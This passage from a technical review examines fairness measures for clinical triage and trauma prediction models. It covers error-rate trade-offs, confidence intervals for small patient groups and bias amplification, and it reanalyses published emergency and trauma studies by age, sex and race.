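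Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed a conflict between two measures of group bias during a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company that developed COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and when the rates are that far apart, equally reliable ratings must produce unequal error rates.

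With *v* for positive predictive value, Chouldechova's formula is

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

If a model has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value in two groups with different rates of severe illness, its false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose each group has 1,000 patients, with severity rates of 10% and 5%, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 25% in both. It would wrongly flag 240 of the 900 non-severe patients in the first group (27%) and 120 of the 950 in the second (13%).

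| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 100 | 50 |
| Severe cases flagged | 80 | 40 |
| All patients flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Patients flagged wrongly | 240 of 900 | 120 of 950 |
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 12.6% |

The model would have to flag 253 non-severe patients in group B, instead of 120, to match the false positive rate in group A. Only 14% of the flags in group B would then be correct, compared with 25% in group A.

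This result concerns positive predictive value at one threshold, and a calibrated score can still have unequal predictive values. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. Suppose severe cases have an average predicted risk of *a*, and non-severe cases an average of *b*, in both groups. If the model is calibrated, the predicted risks in a group add up to its number of severe cases, so *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, where *p* is the share of the group's cases that are severe. Rearranging gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = *b*/(1 − *a*), so both groups must have the same *p* unless prediction is perfect. If severe cases average 30% in both groups, for example, non-severe cases must average 7.8% in group A and 3.7% in group B.

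Petersen and colleagues caution against overinterpreting these theorems. A calibrated model can have equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups at a particular threshold, though its predictive values will then differ. However, the distribution of its scores cannot match across groups for both severe and non-severe cases.

Undertriage is the more serious error in triage because a flag brings care, whereas a flag from COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, could lead to a harsher sentence, so false positives did most of the harm. Hospitals have good reasons to apply one threshold to calibrated risks, since patients with the same predicted risk then get the same treatment. But where severe injury is rarer in one group, a single threshold will often miss a larger share of that group's severely injured patients, and hospitals should measure the difference.

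### Comparing similar patients

These conflicts make a performance gap hard to interpret. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups when the groups differ in their health or circumstances. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness and suggest also comparing performance after adjusting for a chosen difference between the groups.

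Suppose a model finds 70% of severe injuries from falls and 90% of those from other causes, in both women and men. If falls cause 60% of severe injuries among women and 20% among men, the model's sensitivity is 78% for women and 86% for men. Weighting the men's cases so that 60% are from falls lowers their sensitivity to 78%, so the difference in how often falls cause the injuries accounts for the whole gap.

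A gap can be unacceptable even when it has been explained. Severely injured women are still more likely to be missed, and the model may recognise falls poorly only because its developers had few examples. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot always distinguish a badly fitted model from a real difference between groups. The adjusted comparison is most useful for finding a remedy, and the unadjusted gap shows how many patients need one.

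Their analysis also explains the model without a group input in the bell-curve example. If severe cases look the same in every group, and non-severe cases do too, a model that ignores group membership will have the same error rates in every group, even if severe injury is more common in some groups than in others. If severe injury looks different in older patients, error rates may differ between age groups even when the model leaves out age.

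### How precise a gap is

The ten-point sensitivity gap in the first example depends on 50 severe cases in group B. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 67% to 89% for group B's sensitivity and from 87% to 92% for group A's. The simplest 95% interval for the gap runs from −1 to 21 points, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a 20-point gap.

A more refined formula, which builds the interval for the gap from the two Wilson intervals, gives 1 to 23 points, so whether the gap counts as "statistically significant" depends on the formula. The range is more informative than that label. It runs from almost no gap to one that would leave group B with about three times group A's undertriage.

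How precisely a test set measures a group's sensitivity depends on the number of severe cases from that group, not the number of patients. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points either way, a test set needs about 246 severe cases from the group. At the English rate of 3.1%, that means about 7,900 injured patients from the group. If the group makes up 5% of all patients, the whole test set would need nearly 160,000. Petersen and colleagues consider it at least as important to represent small groups in the test data as in the training data.

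Sensitivity estimates are less precise for intersectional groups because each group has fewer cases. If group B's 50 severe cases are split evenly by sex and into two age bands, each of the four groups has about 12. A model that finds 10 of 12 has an estimated sensitivity of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 95%.

Bootstrap intervals can be misleading for small groups. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws many random samples from the test patients, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of early-warning systems, used 5,000 samples to put intervals around results for patient groups, including one with only 42 patients. But *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small groups and proposes Bayesian methods instead. For example, if a model finds all 12 severe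 cases in a group, every resample will also show 100%, so the bootstrap interval will show no uncertainty. The Wilson interval for the same result goes down to 76%.

With so few cases, the conclusion depends on whether fairness or unfairness has to be proved. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) shows that in very small groups it is hard to reject either the claim that a model is fair or the claim that it is unfair. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group. Group B's result of 80% is too uncertain to show whether the model meets that requirement. Since a missed severe injury can be fatal, the safer course is to treat the model's performance in that group as unproven.

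Comparing many groups can exaggerate gaps, because a model will do badly on some groups by chance. If ten groups have 50 severe cases each and the model's true sensitivity is 80% in every group, the highest and lowest measured sensitivities will differ by about 17 points on average, and the lowest will average about 71%. A developer who picks the worst group after seeing the results will therefore tend to overstate how badly the model does on that group.

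Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six summaries of group differences that they examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups. They recommend measuring how much performance varies between groups with

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error.

The subtraction removes the variation expected from chance. If an analyst bootstraps this measure, the correction has to be about twice as large, because resampling adds more random variation. In simulations with 100 groups of 50 people and no true differences, ordinary bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero, while 99.7% of the intervals with the larger correction did.

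On US census data, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in sensitivity by race and age, but the corrected intervals were compatible with no difference. Some of the groups were tiny, so this doesn't prove that the model performed equally well in every group.

Another safeguard is to require stronger evidence when making more comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all other patients and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. If group B were one of ten groups, the simple interval for its gap would widen to −6 to 26 points. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect, so it works best with a short list of comparisons chosen in advance.

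The statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) can help with the many possible combinations of groups. It calculates intervals for intersectional groups and lets the analyst set a minimum group size. But as Lum and colleagues note, leaving out small groups can further marginalise the people in them. It is better to publish the counts and the wide intervals, even when the results are inconclusive.

Comparing calibration error between groups requires care because the usual measures are higher in small groups, even when the model is equally well calibrated. Suppose a band of patients has a predicted and true risk of 10%. The observed rate will differ from 10% by about 3 percentage points on average if the band has 50 patients, and by about 0.3 if it has 5,000. The usual measures ignore the sign of these differences, so they count random variation as error. Petersen and colleagues propose a measure that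 removes much of this bias, and *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) offers further corrections.

### A worked case: emergency return visits

Few published models come with any of these measures. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on predicting cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19. Some compared AUROCs between groups, but none used a fairness measure such as equalized odds. The review didn't cover triage, and it could have missed better practice elsewhere because it focused on prominent papers. A separate search by the reviewers found five papers on new clinical models that made fairness measures central to their evaluation.

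*Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) did report errors by group. Its models predicted which adults would make an unscheduled return to a Shanghai emergency department within 72 hours of going home. The predictions concern discharge rather than triage, but the same measures apply. The best model was the neural network TabNet, which the researchers tested on 42,957 visits. Sensitivity here is the share of returning patients whom the model flagged.

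| Age | Visits | Returned | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–40 | 13,301 | 6.5% | 0.839 | 82.8% | 26.3% |
| 41–65 | 12,100 | 12.9% | 0.799 | 81.4% | 37.3% |
| Over 65 | 17,556 | 27.4% | 0.664 | 80.5% | 43.8% |

Sensitivity is almost the same at all ages, yet accuracy falls by 17.5 points. The study gives no false positive rates by age, but a reader can derive them. Accuracy is the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), where *p* is now the share who returned, so

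*f* = 1 − (accuracy − *ps*)/(1 − *p*).

For the youngest group, the rate is 1 − (0.839 − 0.065 × 0.828)/0.935, or about 16%. It is about 20% for the middle group and 39% for the oldest. The positive predictive values calculated from these rates match those in the table, so the figures by age are consistent with one another.

Fan and colleagues judged the differences in accuracy clinically acceptable and saw the results as "supporting equitable clinical deployment". The model comes close to equal opportunity, as the sensitivity gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 2.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. But the false positive rate gap is 23 points, with an interval of about one point either way, so the model clearly fails equalized odds. The average absolute odds difference is about 13 points.

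Nearly all of the fall in accuracy for patients over 65 comes from false positives. The model wrongly flagged about 2,900 more of these patients than it would have at the youngest group's false positive rate. At that rate, with sensitivity unchanged, its accuracy for patients over 65 would have been about 0.83. The difference in return rates explains little of the fall.

A higher threshold for older patients would reduce those false positives, but the model would also miss more returns. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, holding the false positive rate to 16% in both groups would mean finding only about 56% of the returns among older patients. Under the same assumption, the AUROC is about 0.91 in the youngest group and 0.79 in the oldest, so the model is much worse at distinguishing who will return among older patients, even though its sensitivity is equal in the two groups.

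Positive predictive value, by contrast, was higher for older patients. Flags were correct 44% of the time for them but only 26% of the time for the youngest, because older people returned more than four times as often. Whether the model is equitable depends on what staff do with a flag. If they make a follow-up call, older patients may benefit from the extra attention even when it proves unnecessary. If they keep patients in the department longer, the burden falls mostly on older patients who would have been fine at home. The study supports the claim that the model is equally sensitive across age groups, but not that it is fair in general.

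The study's results by triage level are less reliable. The four levels together include every test visit, so overall accuracy must lie between the lowest and highest of their accuracies. But overall accuracy is 0.756 and the lowest of the four is 0.758, so at least one of the reported accuracies must be wrong. The accuracies by diagnosis don't average to the overall figure either. In the most urgent level, only five patients returned and the model flagged four of them, which gives a sensitivity of 80% with an interval from 37% to 97%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this group is too small for a reliable estimate.

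### Measuring amplification

A gap between groups doesn't by itself show that the model created or enlarged it. Showing that requires comparing the model with a baseline. The baseline can be the training labels, a simpler model or clinicians' own triage decisions, and each comparison measures something different.

**Against the training labels.** This comparison tests whether predictions differ between groups by more than the labels do. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, developed a score for it, and *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) writes out the general formula. For one outcome and two groups, where severe injury is more common in group A, it reduces to

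amplification = ½[(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>) − (*r*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)].

Zero means that the predictions differ between groups exactly as much as the labels do, and a negative value means that they differ less.

The threshold strongly affects the score. In the bell-curve example, 10% of group A and 5% of group B are severely injured. At the 7% threshold, the calibrated model with the group input flags 39% of group A and 19% of group B, which gives a score of about 7 points. If the hospital flagged only as many patients as are severely injured, the score would fall to about 1.4 points. The average predicted risks exactly match the injury rates of 10% and 5%, so a score based on them would be zero.

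Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed an earlier image study and found that adjusting one threshold cut its measured bias amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Triage thresholds are deliberately low, so developers should compare both the average predicted risk and the share of patients flagged with the labels.

The earlier study used an older score based on which group supplies most of the positive cases, which can be misleading when groups differ in size. For example, if 45 of 900 younger patients and 20 of 100 older patients are severely injured, older patients have four times the risk, but 69% of the severe cases are younger, so the older score would link severe injury to youth. Wang and Russakovsky's score avoids this error by accounting for group size. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) found in *DPA* that some other scores cannot detect amplification in balanced data or cannot register a reduction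 in bias, and they proposed an alternative.

No score of this kind can detect bias in the labels. For example, a model that perfectly reproduced doctors' unequal admission decisions would have zero amplification. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge this limitation and consider other measures better for judging whether resources are shared fairly. They also report that changing only the random starting point of training affects fairness more than accuracy, so a developer should train each model several times.

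The equivalent comparison for a language model is with its training text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found that 65.6% of the demographic associations in ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, contradicted those notes. The audit concludes that the model generated most of this bias itself. But ClinicalBERT's developers started from a model already trained on general text, so some of the bias could have come from that earlier training. Another test changes only the stated race or sex in a case description and doesn't require tracing the bias to its source.

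Comparing a model with a simpler one is the most direct way to test whether added complexity widens gaps between groups. The developer trains both models on the same patients with the same inputs, sets their thresholds to produce the same overall false positive rate, and subtracts the simpler model's sensitivity gap from the more complex one's. A positive result means that complexity widened the gap.

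Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the result. Suppose the simpler model finds 42 of group B's 50 severe cases and the more complex model finds 40, including five found only by the simpler model and three found only by the more complex one. Sensitivity in group B is then 4 points lower with the more complex model, with an interval of about 11 points either way. Testing the models on separate sets of 50 cases would widen the interval to about 15 points either way. Even with the same patients, a difference of two cases is weak evidence that complexity did harm.

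That interval accounts only for random variation in which patients are in the test set, so the developer should also refit both models on resampled training data.

Bell and Sagun measure how joint training affects the gap between groups by dividing the jointly trained model's gap by the gap between separately trained models. Subramonian and colleagues average the errors over random training sets before calculating this ratio, which makes it more stable. The ratio can still be large when the gaps are small. If the separate models' gap is 0.5 points and the joint model's is 2 points, the ratio is 4, although the joint model adds only 1.5 points.

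A hospital deciding whether to use a model also needs to know whether it would be fairer than current human triage. Suppose nurses identify 75% of the severe cases in group A and 60% of those in group B, while a model with the same overall false positive rate identifies 90% and 80%. The model would narrow the gap from 15 percentage points to 10 and identify more of the severe cases in both groups, so rejecting it because a gap remains would leave both groups worse off.

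The comparison can mislead if the outcome depends on the nurses' decisions, because the records may count a nurse's miss as correct and the model's flag as a false positive. Using an outcome such as the need for ventilation reduces this problem, as it does for training labels. Reviewing a random sample of the patients the nurses rated low priority can show how often the records are wrong.

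## What trauma and emergency studies found when they compared groups

Phillips and colleagues designed the trauma study that most directly examines model complexity and group gaps together. Their 50,644 cases came from one Level I centre, the American category for hospitals with the fullest trauma resources. They saw earlier research as split between simple models with poor accuracy and very complex ones that came close to the published targets. Their method examines that trade-off more thoroughly and also evaluates fairness between groups, so that someone choosing a model can weigh complexity, accuracy and fairness together. They also care about how easy a model is to understand.

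Using one centre removes differences between hospitals in scanning and record-keeping. But its registry cannot include severely injured patients whom ambulance crews took elsewhere and nobody transferred, and field triage missed those patients. The sample is also less adequate for comparing groups than its total size suggests. If a quarter of the cases were severe, as in the Norwegian registry, a group with 5% of the severe cases would have about 630. A test set containing a fifth of the data would include about 127 of those, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 7 percentage points.

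The same four researchers published a follow-up in May 2024, listed among Brown's publications as *Assessing and Addressing Model Trustworthiness Trade-offs in Trauma Triage*. In 2023, three of them had also presented a method that uses a model's uncertainty to identify difficult subgroups, which could reveal groups that nobody had defined in advance.

One of the four, Douglas Talbert, led a related project that the US National Institutes of Health funded with $373,481 from September 2022 to August 2026. According to the grant summary, NIH RePORTER's *Making Computerized Trauma Triage Decision Support Accurate and Trustworthy*, the researchers planned to build several complex models from a large and diverse dataset, measure their group fairness and try ways of reducing bias. They argued that approaching the accuracy targets seems to require complex models, because their earlier work had made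 progress with more complex rules and more detailed data. Since both the rules and the data changed, that progress does not show how much complexity contributed. Measuring fairness only in complex models would also not show whether simpler ones had smaller gaps between groups.

The project's other aim was to give paramedics explanations they could trust. In *A Human-Centered Approach to Identifying the Challenges of Automatic Generation*, Talbert, Talbert and colleagues (2026) assessed a first attempt. They translated the output of LIME, a program that estimates which inputs mattered most to a single prediction, into language for clinicians, and identified several problems to solve first. Such an explanation might help a paramedic notice that a model is relying on a patient's age, but checking whether the model misses more older patients requires comparing its errors across age groups.

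### A logistic regression that misses older patients

Most other studies test a single model. *Prospective validation of a hospital triage predictive model to decrease undertriage* (Biesboer, Pokrzywa and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative of these because it gives enough figures to recalculate the results for each group. Its model, NEI-6, is a logistic regression that predicts whether an injured patient will need an emergency intervention within six hours, such as an operation, a chest tube or a large transfusion. If the model predicts yes, the hospital should activate its full trauma team.

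The researchers retrained the model because an earlier version had performed poorly for patients with penetrating injuries, older adults, and racial and ethnic minorities. They then tested it on 2,476 patients at four American hospitals and one in Saudi Arabia. Staff entered details from the field into a mobile app, but the hospitals chose the activation level as usual, so the predictions did not affect care.

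Biesboer and colleagues reported undertriage of 8.4% for patients aged 65 and over, 7.7% for Black patients, 8.8% for blunt injuries and 31.2% for penetrating ones. They concluded that the model works well for groups with historically high undertriage but that hospitals should use it only for blunt injuries. These rates are shares of the patients the model did not flag (the matrix method). The usual undertriage rate, which can be calculated from the sensitivities in the same study, shows a different pattern.

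| Patients | Undertriage as reported | Undertriage (1 − sensitivity) | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.1% | 17.0% | 36.3% | 0.80 |
| Under 65 | 9.5% | 13.4% | 44.4% | 0.79 |
| 65 and over | 8.4% | 36.5% | 14.0% | 0.79 |
| White | 9.8% | 25.4% | 27.5% | 0.78 |
| Black | 7.7% | 6.4% | 59.0% | 0.79 |
| Blunt injury | 8.8% | 26.7% | 26.8% | 0.78 |
| Penetrating injury | 31.2% | 1.9% | 95.6% | 0.67 |

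The ranking reverses for both age and type of injury. About 104 of the older patients needed an intervention, and the model missed 38 of them. The reported rate looks low because it is those 38 divided by the roughly 450 older patients the model did not flag, most of whom needed nothing urgent. For penetrating injuries, the denominator is only 16, because the model flagged all but 16 of the 515 patients. Five of those 16 needed an intervention.

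The sensitivity gap between younger and older patients is 23 points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 33 by the usual formula. Biesboer and colleagues compare their model's 8.4% with published undertriage of up to 61% among severely injured older adults. The 61% appears to be a share of the severely injured, so the model's 36.5% is a closer match than its 8.4%. The model may still be an improvement, but a much smaller one than the comparison suggests.

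The gap probably comes from the threshold for flagging patients. About 18% of the older patients needed an intervention, compared with 30% of the younger ones, and the model flagged 23% of the older patients and 57% of the younger ones. It ranks patients equally well in both age groups, with an AUROC of 0.79 in each. A shortage of older patients cannot explain the gap, since they made up 45% of the training data and only 24% of the test data. A more flexible model that estimated the risk of needing an intervention equally well would probably miss a similar share of older patients at the same threshold.

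The outcome may also undercount older patients who needed an intervention, because it treats anyone who didn't get one as not having needed one. Surgeons may operate less often on frail patients, and older patients may be more likely to decline surgery.

The gap between Black and White patients runs in the same direction on both measures, but it is 2 points for reported undertriage and 19 points for sensitivity, with an interval of about 13 to 25. Among patients who needed no intervention, the model also wrongly flagged more than twice as large a share of Black patients as of White patients. Race was not an input to the model. Black patients may have had more penetrating injuries, which the model almost always flags, or more of them may have gone to hospitals with low thresholds. Comparing Black and White patients with blunt injuries at the same hospital would help separate these explanations.

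### Would a more complex model help?

The results for penetrating injuries show how a simple model can have excellent sensitivity in a group while barely distinguishing between the patients in it. The model multiplies the odds of needing an intervention by 3.59 for an assault, 2.26 for a firearm injury and 3.11 for a gunshot wound to the trunk. A patient to whom all three apply has about 25 times the odds of an otherwise identical patient, which puts nearly everyone with such an injury above the threshold regardless of their vital signs.

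The researchers fitted curves rather than straight lines for age, blood pressure, pulse and consciousness, so the risk could, for example, rise at both low and high blood pressures. But they describe no terms that combine inputs, so a given pulse changes the odds by the same factor whether the patient has a stab wound or has fallen. Boosted trees could fit a different pattern for each type of injury.

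Biesboer and colleagues tried a simpler version of that idea by fitting a separate logistic regression to penetrating injuries. It also performed poorly, so sharing weights with blunt injuries cannot be the only problem. The researchers suspect missing inputs, such as the exact location of the wound, the type of firearm and the number of wounds. No model can recover these details if they were not recorded. The training data held only 1,100 penetrating injuries, so variance may have contributed too. Fitting boosted trees to the same patients would show whether combinations of the existing inputs help.

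The thresholds also affect the overall result. The researchers chose one for each hospital using the same patients on whom they tested the model, and counted a missed case as four times as harmful as a false positive. With a single threshold for all five hospitals, the model's reported undertriage was 13.0% and its overtriage (1 minus positive predictive value) was 48.8%, compared with 13.1% and 50.4% for the hospitals' own triage. These rates imply that both the model and the staff identified about 70% of the patients who needed an intervention.

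With a separate threshold for each hospital, the model found about 80 more of these patients than the staff did and wrongly flagged about 165 more people. That may be a good trade-off, but most of the gain comes from flagging more people, and some may come from fitting the thresholds to the test data. Two of the researchers hold a patent on the model, so an independent test with thresholds fixed in advance would be especially useful.

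### Equal sensitivity from flagging nearly everyone

A low enough threshold can make sensitivity nearly equal between groups even if the model ranks patients in some groups less accurately. Makutonin, Sapre and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme example in *Derivation and validation of a clinical prediction score for ICU utilization*. They used about 2.4 million records from the American national trauma registry to predict which patients would need intensive care. They fitted a logistic regression to records from 2015 to 2020, set its threshold to reach 99% sensitivity, and tested it on patients from 2021.

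Sensitivity in 2021 was 99.0%, but specificity was 9.9%, so the model flagged about nine in ten of the patients who did not need intensive care. It was slightly better at ranking White patients, men and people with Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers people 65 and over. At this threshold, those differences can have little effect on undertriage. Even if every missed patient belonged to a group that made up 10% of the intensive-care cases, sensitivity in that group would be about 90%. A hospital that raised the threshold to reduce false alarms would have to measure the gaps again.

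The type of hospital made a much larger difference. The researchers trained the model on centres that the American College of Surgeons had verified as Level I or II. In Level I and II centres without that verification, sensitivity fell to 73%. These hospitals may treat different patients, record them differently or have different rules for admitting people to intensive care. Different admission rules would change the outcome itself, because the model predicts the decision to admit.

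If a model is less sensitive at some hospitals than others, it can miss more cases in the patient groups that use those hospitals more. Suppose 40% of one group's intensive-care cases and 10% of another's are in unverified centres. Even if the model is equally sensitive for both groups within each kind of hospital, it will identify 89% of the first group's cases and 96% of the second's. Collecting more data from verified centres, or fitting a more flexible model to that data, would not reliably fix this.

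### Who goes by helicopter

A simple score can also be fairer than the decisions it would replace. *Air Medical Prehospital Triage Score and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2026) examined a score that helps crews decide whether to send an injured patient by helicopter or by road. The study covered 307,831 patients in Pennsylvania from 2000 to 2020 who were at least five miles from the trauma centre. In practice, Asian, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than White patients to go by air. When the researchers assigned transport by the score instead, they found no significant association between the type of transport and race or ethnicity.

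Two measures of neighbourhood deprivation accounted for 38% and 40% of the link between race and transport, and a third accounted for 13%. These estimates rest on strong causal assumptions, but they suggest that crews' judgements about individual patients are only part of the explanation. Another factor could be the availability of helicopters or landing sites, which a new score would not change.

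Following the score could plausibly reduce deaths. Among patients with at least two points, who qualify for a helicopter, those who flew had 24% lower odds of dying than those who went by road (95% interval 1% to 42% lower). The printed P value of 0.40 does not fit that interval, which implies a value of about 0.04. Because the study examined past journeys, it could not test whether crews would follow the score or whether doing so would save lives.

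The lack of association with race is also closer to demographic parity than to equal sensitivity. If one group needs a helicopter more often, a score that assigns the same share of each group to air transport may miss more of that group's urgent cases. The score may well avoid this, but showing that requires an outcome measure of who needed air transport. With only 2,727 Asian patients, a modest difference in assignment for that group could have gone undetected.

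### A neural network trained on uncertain labels

Emergency-department data also have unreliable triage labels. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on ambulance records from a German emergency department. The model combines a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with a second network for vital signs and other structured data. Expert rules help it catch the most urgent cases. It predicts a level on the Manchester Triage System, where red is the most urgent and orange is next.

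| Patients | Red: sensitivity | Red: positive predictive value | Orange: sensitivity | Orange: positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 21% | 53% | 20% |
| Men | 87% | 27% | 57% | 23% |
| Women | 85% | 16% | 49% | 17% |
| Under 18 | 78% | 30% | 40% | 33% |
| Over 85 | 88% | 16% | 44% | 13% |
| Age not recorded | 67% | 36% | 45% | 45% |

The model's sensitivity for red cases is nearly the same for men and women, but its red predictions are correct much less often for women. If the false positive rate is the same for both sexes, this difference means red cases are about half as common among women. For orange cases, the model's sensitivity is 8 points lower for women. However, the model may assign a missed orange case to red, so some of these errors are overtriage.

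Roller and colleagues describe a very strong drop in performance for the oldest patients. For red cases, only positive predictive value drops, while sensitivity is slightly higher than average. Sensitivity for red cases is lowest among people with no recorded age. This group may include patients who could not give their details, and a comparison by sex and age alone would leave them out.

A manual review found that about 30% of the triage labels were wrong, which could by itself produce a gap between groups. Roller and colleagues note that triage staff tend to overtriage children. If some children labeled orange should have been yellow, a model that correctly predicts yellow for them will have a lower measured sensitivity for orange. The model may therefore miss fewer urgent cases among children than its 40% sensitivity for orange implies. The study gives no confidence intervals for the triage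 results, so some of the differences may also be due to chance.

The researchers saw a similar pattern when they used the transformer-based model without the expert rules, so the rules probably did not create the gaps. But both versions are complex, and a logistic regression using the same vital signs would be a better test of whether complexity contributed.

In their second dataset, from an American intensive-care unit, the model again did not perform worst for the smallest group. For predicting death, the AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.89 for White patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.97 for Hispanic patients. Black patients made up 9% of the data, Asian patients 2% and Hispanic patients 3%. A significance test found that the model did better for White patients than for Black patients, but not better for White patients than for Asian patients. Chen, Johansson and Sontag's much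 simpler model of deaths in intensive care also had its lowest error among Hispanic patients, so the better performance for this group does not seem to depend on a flexible model.

### Boosted trees and current practice in Norway

Bakidou and colleagues (2026) broke down their Norwegian results by age, sex and region, but divided each group's missed cases by all the severe cases in the sample rather than by that group's own severe cases. At a false positive rate of 35%, they reported undertriage of 5.6% for women and 11.1% for men, which together make up the overall 16.8%. Because these figures depend heavily on how many severely injured patients each group has, they do not support the study's statements that the boosted trees were most accurate for women and least accurate for men, or that undertriage in every group was far below the 5% target.

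The figures allow a comparison between the model and current practice within each group. Both miss rates have the same denominator, the group's number of severe cases, so dividing the model's misses by current misses gives the ratio of the two rates.

| Patients | Share of all severe cases missed now | Share missed by the model | Fall in missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–45 | 15.0% | 7.9% | 47% |
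| Aged 46–60 | 12.6% | 4.0% | 68% |
| Aged 61–75 | 14.8% | 2.5% | 83% |
| Over 75 | 13.1% | 2.2% | 83% |
| Women | 16.1% | 5.6% | 65% |
| Men | 39.9% | 11.1% | 72% |

All of these groups gain, older patients most. Some of the gain comes from flagging more people, since the current false positive rate is 30.6%. "Missed now" is an approximation, because it counts every severely injured patient taken to a hospital other than the four main trauma centres, even when the crew was too far from those centres to have much choice.

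Women gain slightly less than men. The same is true at the lower threshold, where the model misses 5% of severe cases overall. There, missed cases fall by 88% for women and 92% for men. Women account for 40% of the remaining misses but only 32% of the patients. If severe injury were equally common in both sexes, undertriage would be 6.3% for women and 4.4% for men. If it is rarer among women, the true gap is wider. Calculating the actual gap would require the number of severely injured women and men.

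The age pattern is the opposite of the one in Biesboer and colleagues' study, where the logistic regression missed far more older patients. The boosted trees may not be the reason, because the two models also predict different outcomes. An older person with a grade-4 head injury who needs no emergency procedure would count as severe in the Norwegian study but not in the American one. The inputs and thresholds differ too. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would have to use both kinds of model to predict both outcomes in the same patients.

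### Which comparisons isolate complexity

These studies differ in what they hold constant, and that determines what their group results can show.

| Study | What it compares | What the group results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Models of different complexity, same centre | Whether gaps change with complexity |
| Roller and colleagues | A neural model with and without expert rules | Whether the rules changed the gaps |
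| Bakidou and colleagues (2026) | Boosted trees and current triage | Which groups gain most from the model |
| *Air Medical Prehospital Triage Score and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* | A simple score and actual transport | Whether the score would change who flies |
| Biesboer and colleagues | Patient groups within one logistic regression | How uneven a simple model can be |
| Makutonin and colleagues | Patient groups and hospitals within one logistic regression | How performance varies at one very low threshold |

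Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* (2025) summarizes the children's hospital study by Coggan and colleagues, which tested whether a model trained on past admissions would reproduce the disparities in them. The study compared the model with doctors' decisions, so it can show whether the model inherited bias, but not whether a simpler model would inherit less.

Varying a model's complexity doesn't isolate the effect of complexity if something else changes with it. In *The trade-offs in field trauma triage*, Newgard, Hsia and colleagues fitted decision trees to data from 89,261 injured patients, 5,711 of them severely injured. The trees could draw on 40 inputs, including the 31 field-triage criteria then in use. As the researchers raised sensitivity from 87.5% towards 95%, the trees became more complex and specificity fell from 62.8% to 18.7%. At those rates, finding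 about 430 more severe cases would mean wrongly flagging almost 37,000 more patients, or about 86 for each additional case.

The larger trees were more sensitive because the researchers asked for fewer missed cases, so their lower specificity does not mean that complexity made them less accurate. Comparing groups across such trees would have the same problem, because sensitivity gaps between groups tend to shrink when a model flags nearly everyone, and a reader could mistake that for a benefit of complexity.

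Some recent studies of trauma models report no results by patient group. In *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma*, Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the records of 9,496 Danish patients to update each patient's predicted risk of death throughout their care. Its AUROC was 0.91 one hour after first contact and 0.96 with the full record. They compared it with two established trauma scores but not with boosted trees or another simpler type of machine-learning model. They acknowledge that its accuracy by age and sex is unknown and must be established before clinical use.

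Millarch and colleagues postponed the group analysis to a later study, in which they can choose the groups, sample size and fairness measure in advance. That is reasonable, because only 67 patients in their test set died. If a third of them were women, as in the full data, about 22 women in the test set died. A model that identified 18 of them would have a sensitivity of 82%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 93%.

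Trauma registries with thousands of severe cases are large enough to avoid this problem. Researchers who have already fitted both logistic regression and boosted trees to the same patients could test the effect of model complexity without collecting new data. They would need to publish four counts for each model and patient group: severe cases flagged, severe cases missed, other patients flagged, and other patients not flagged.

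## Correcting for imbalance and what the corrections cost

A developer who finds that a triage model misses too many patients in one group will often try to rebalance the training data. This can mean correcting for class imbalance, which gives more influence to severe cases from any group, or correcting for group imbalance, which gives more influence to the records of a small group. Using a class correction to close a gap between groups usually just flags more patients in every group, which a hospital could do by lowering the threshold for flagging a patient.

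### How balancing inflates predicted risk

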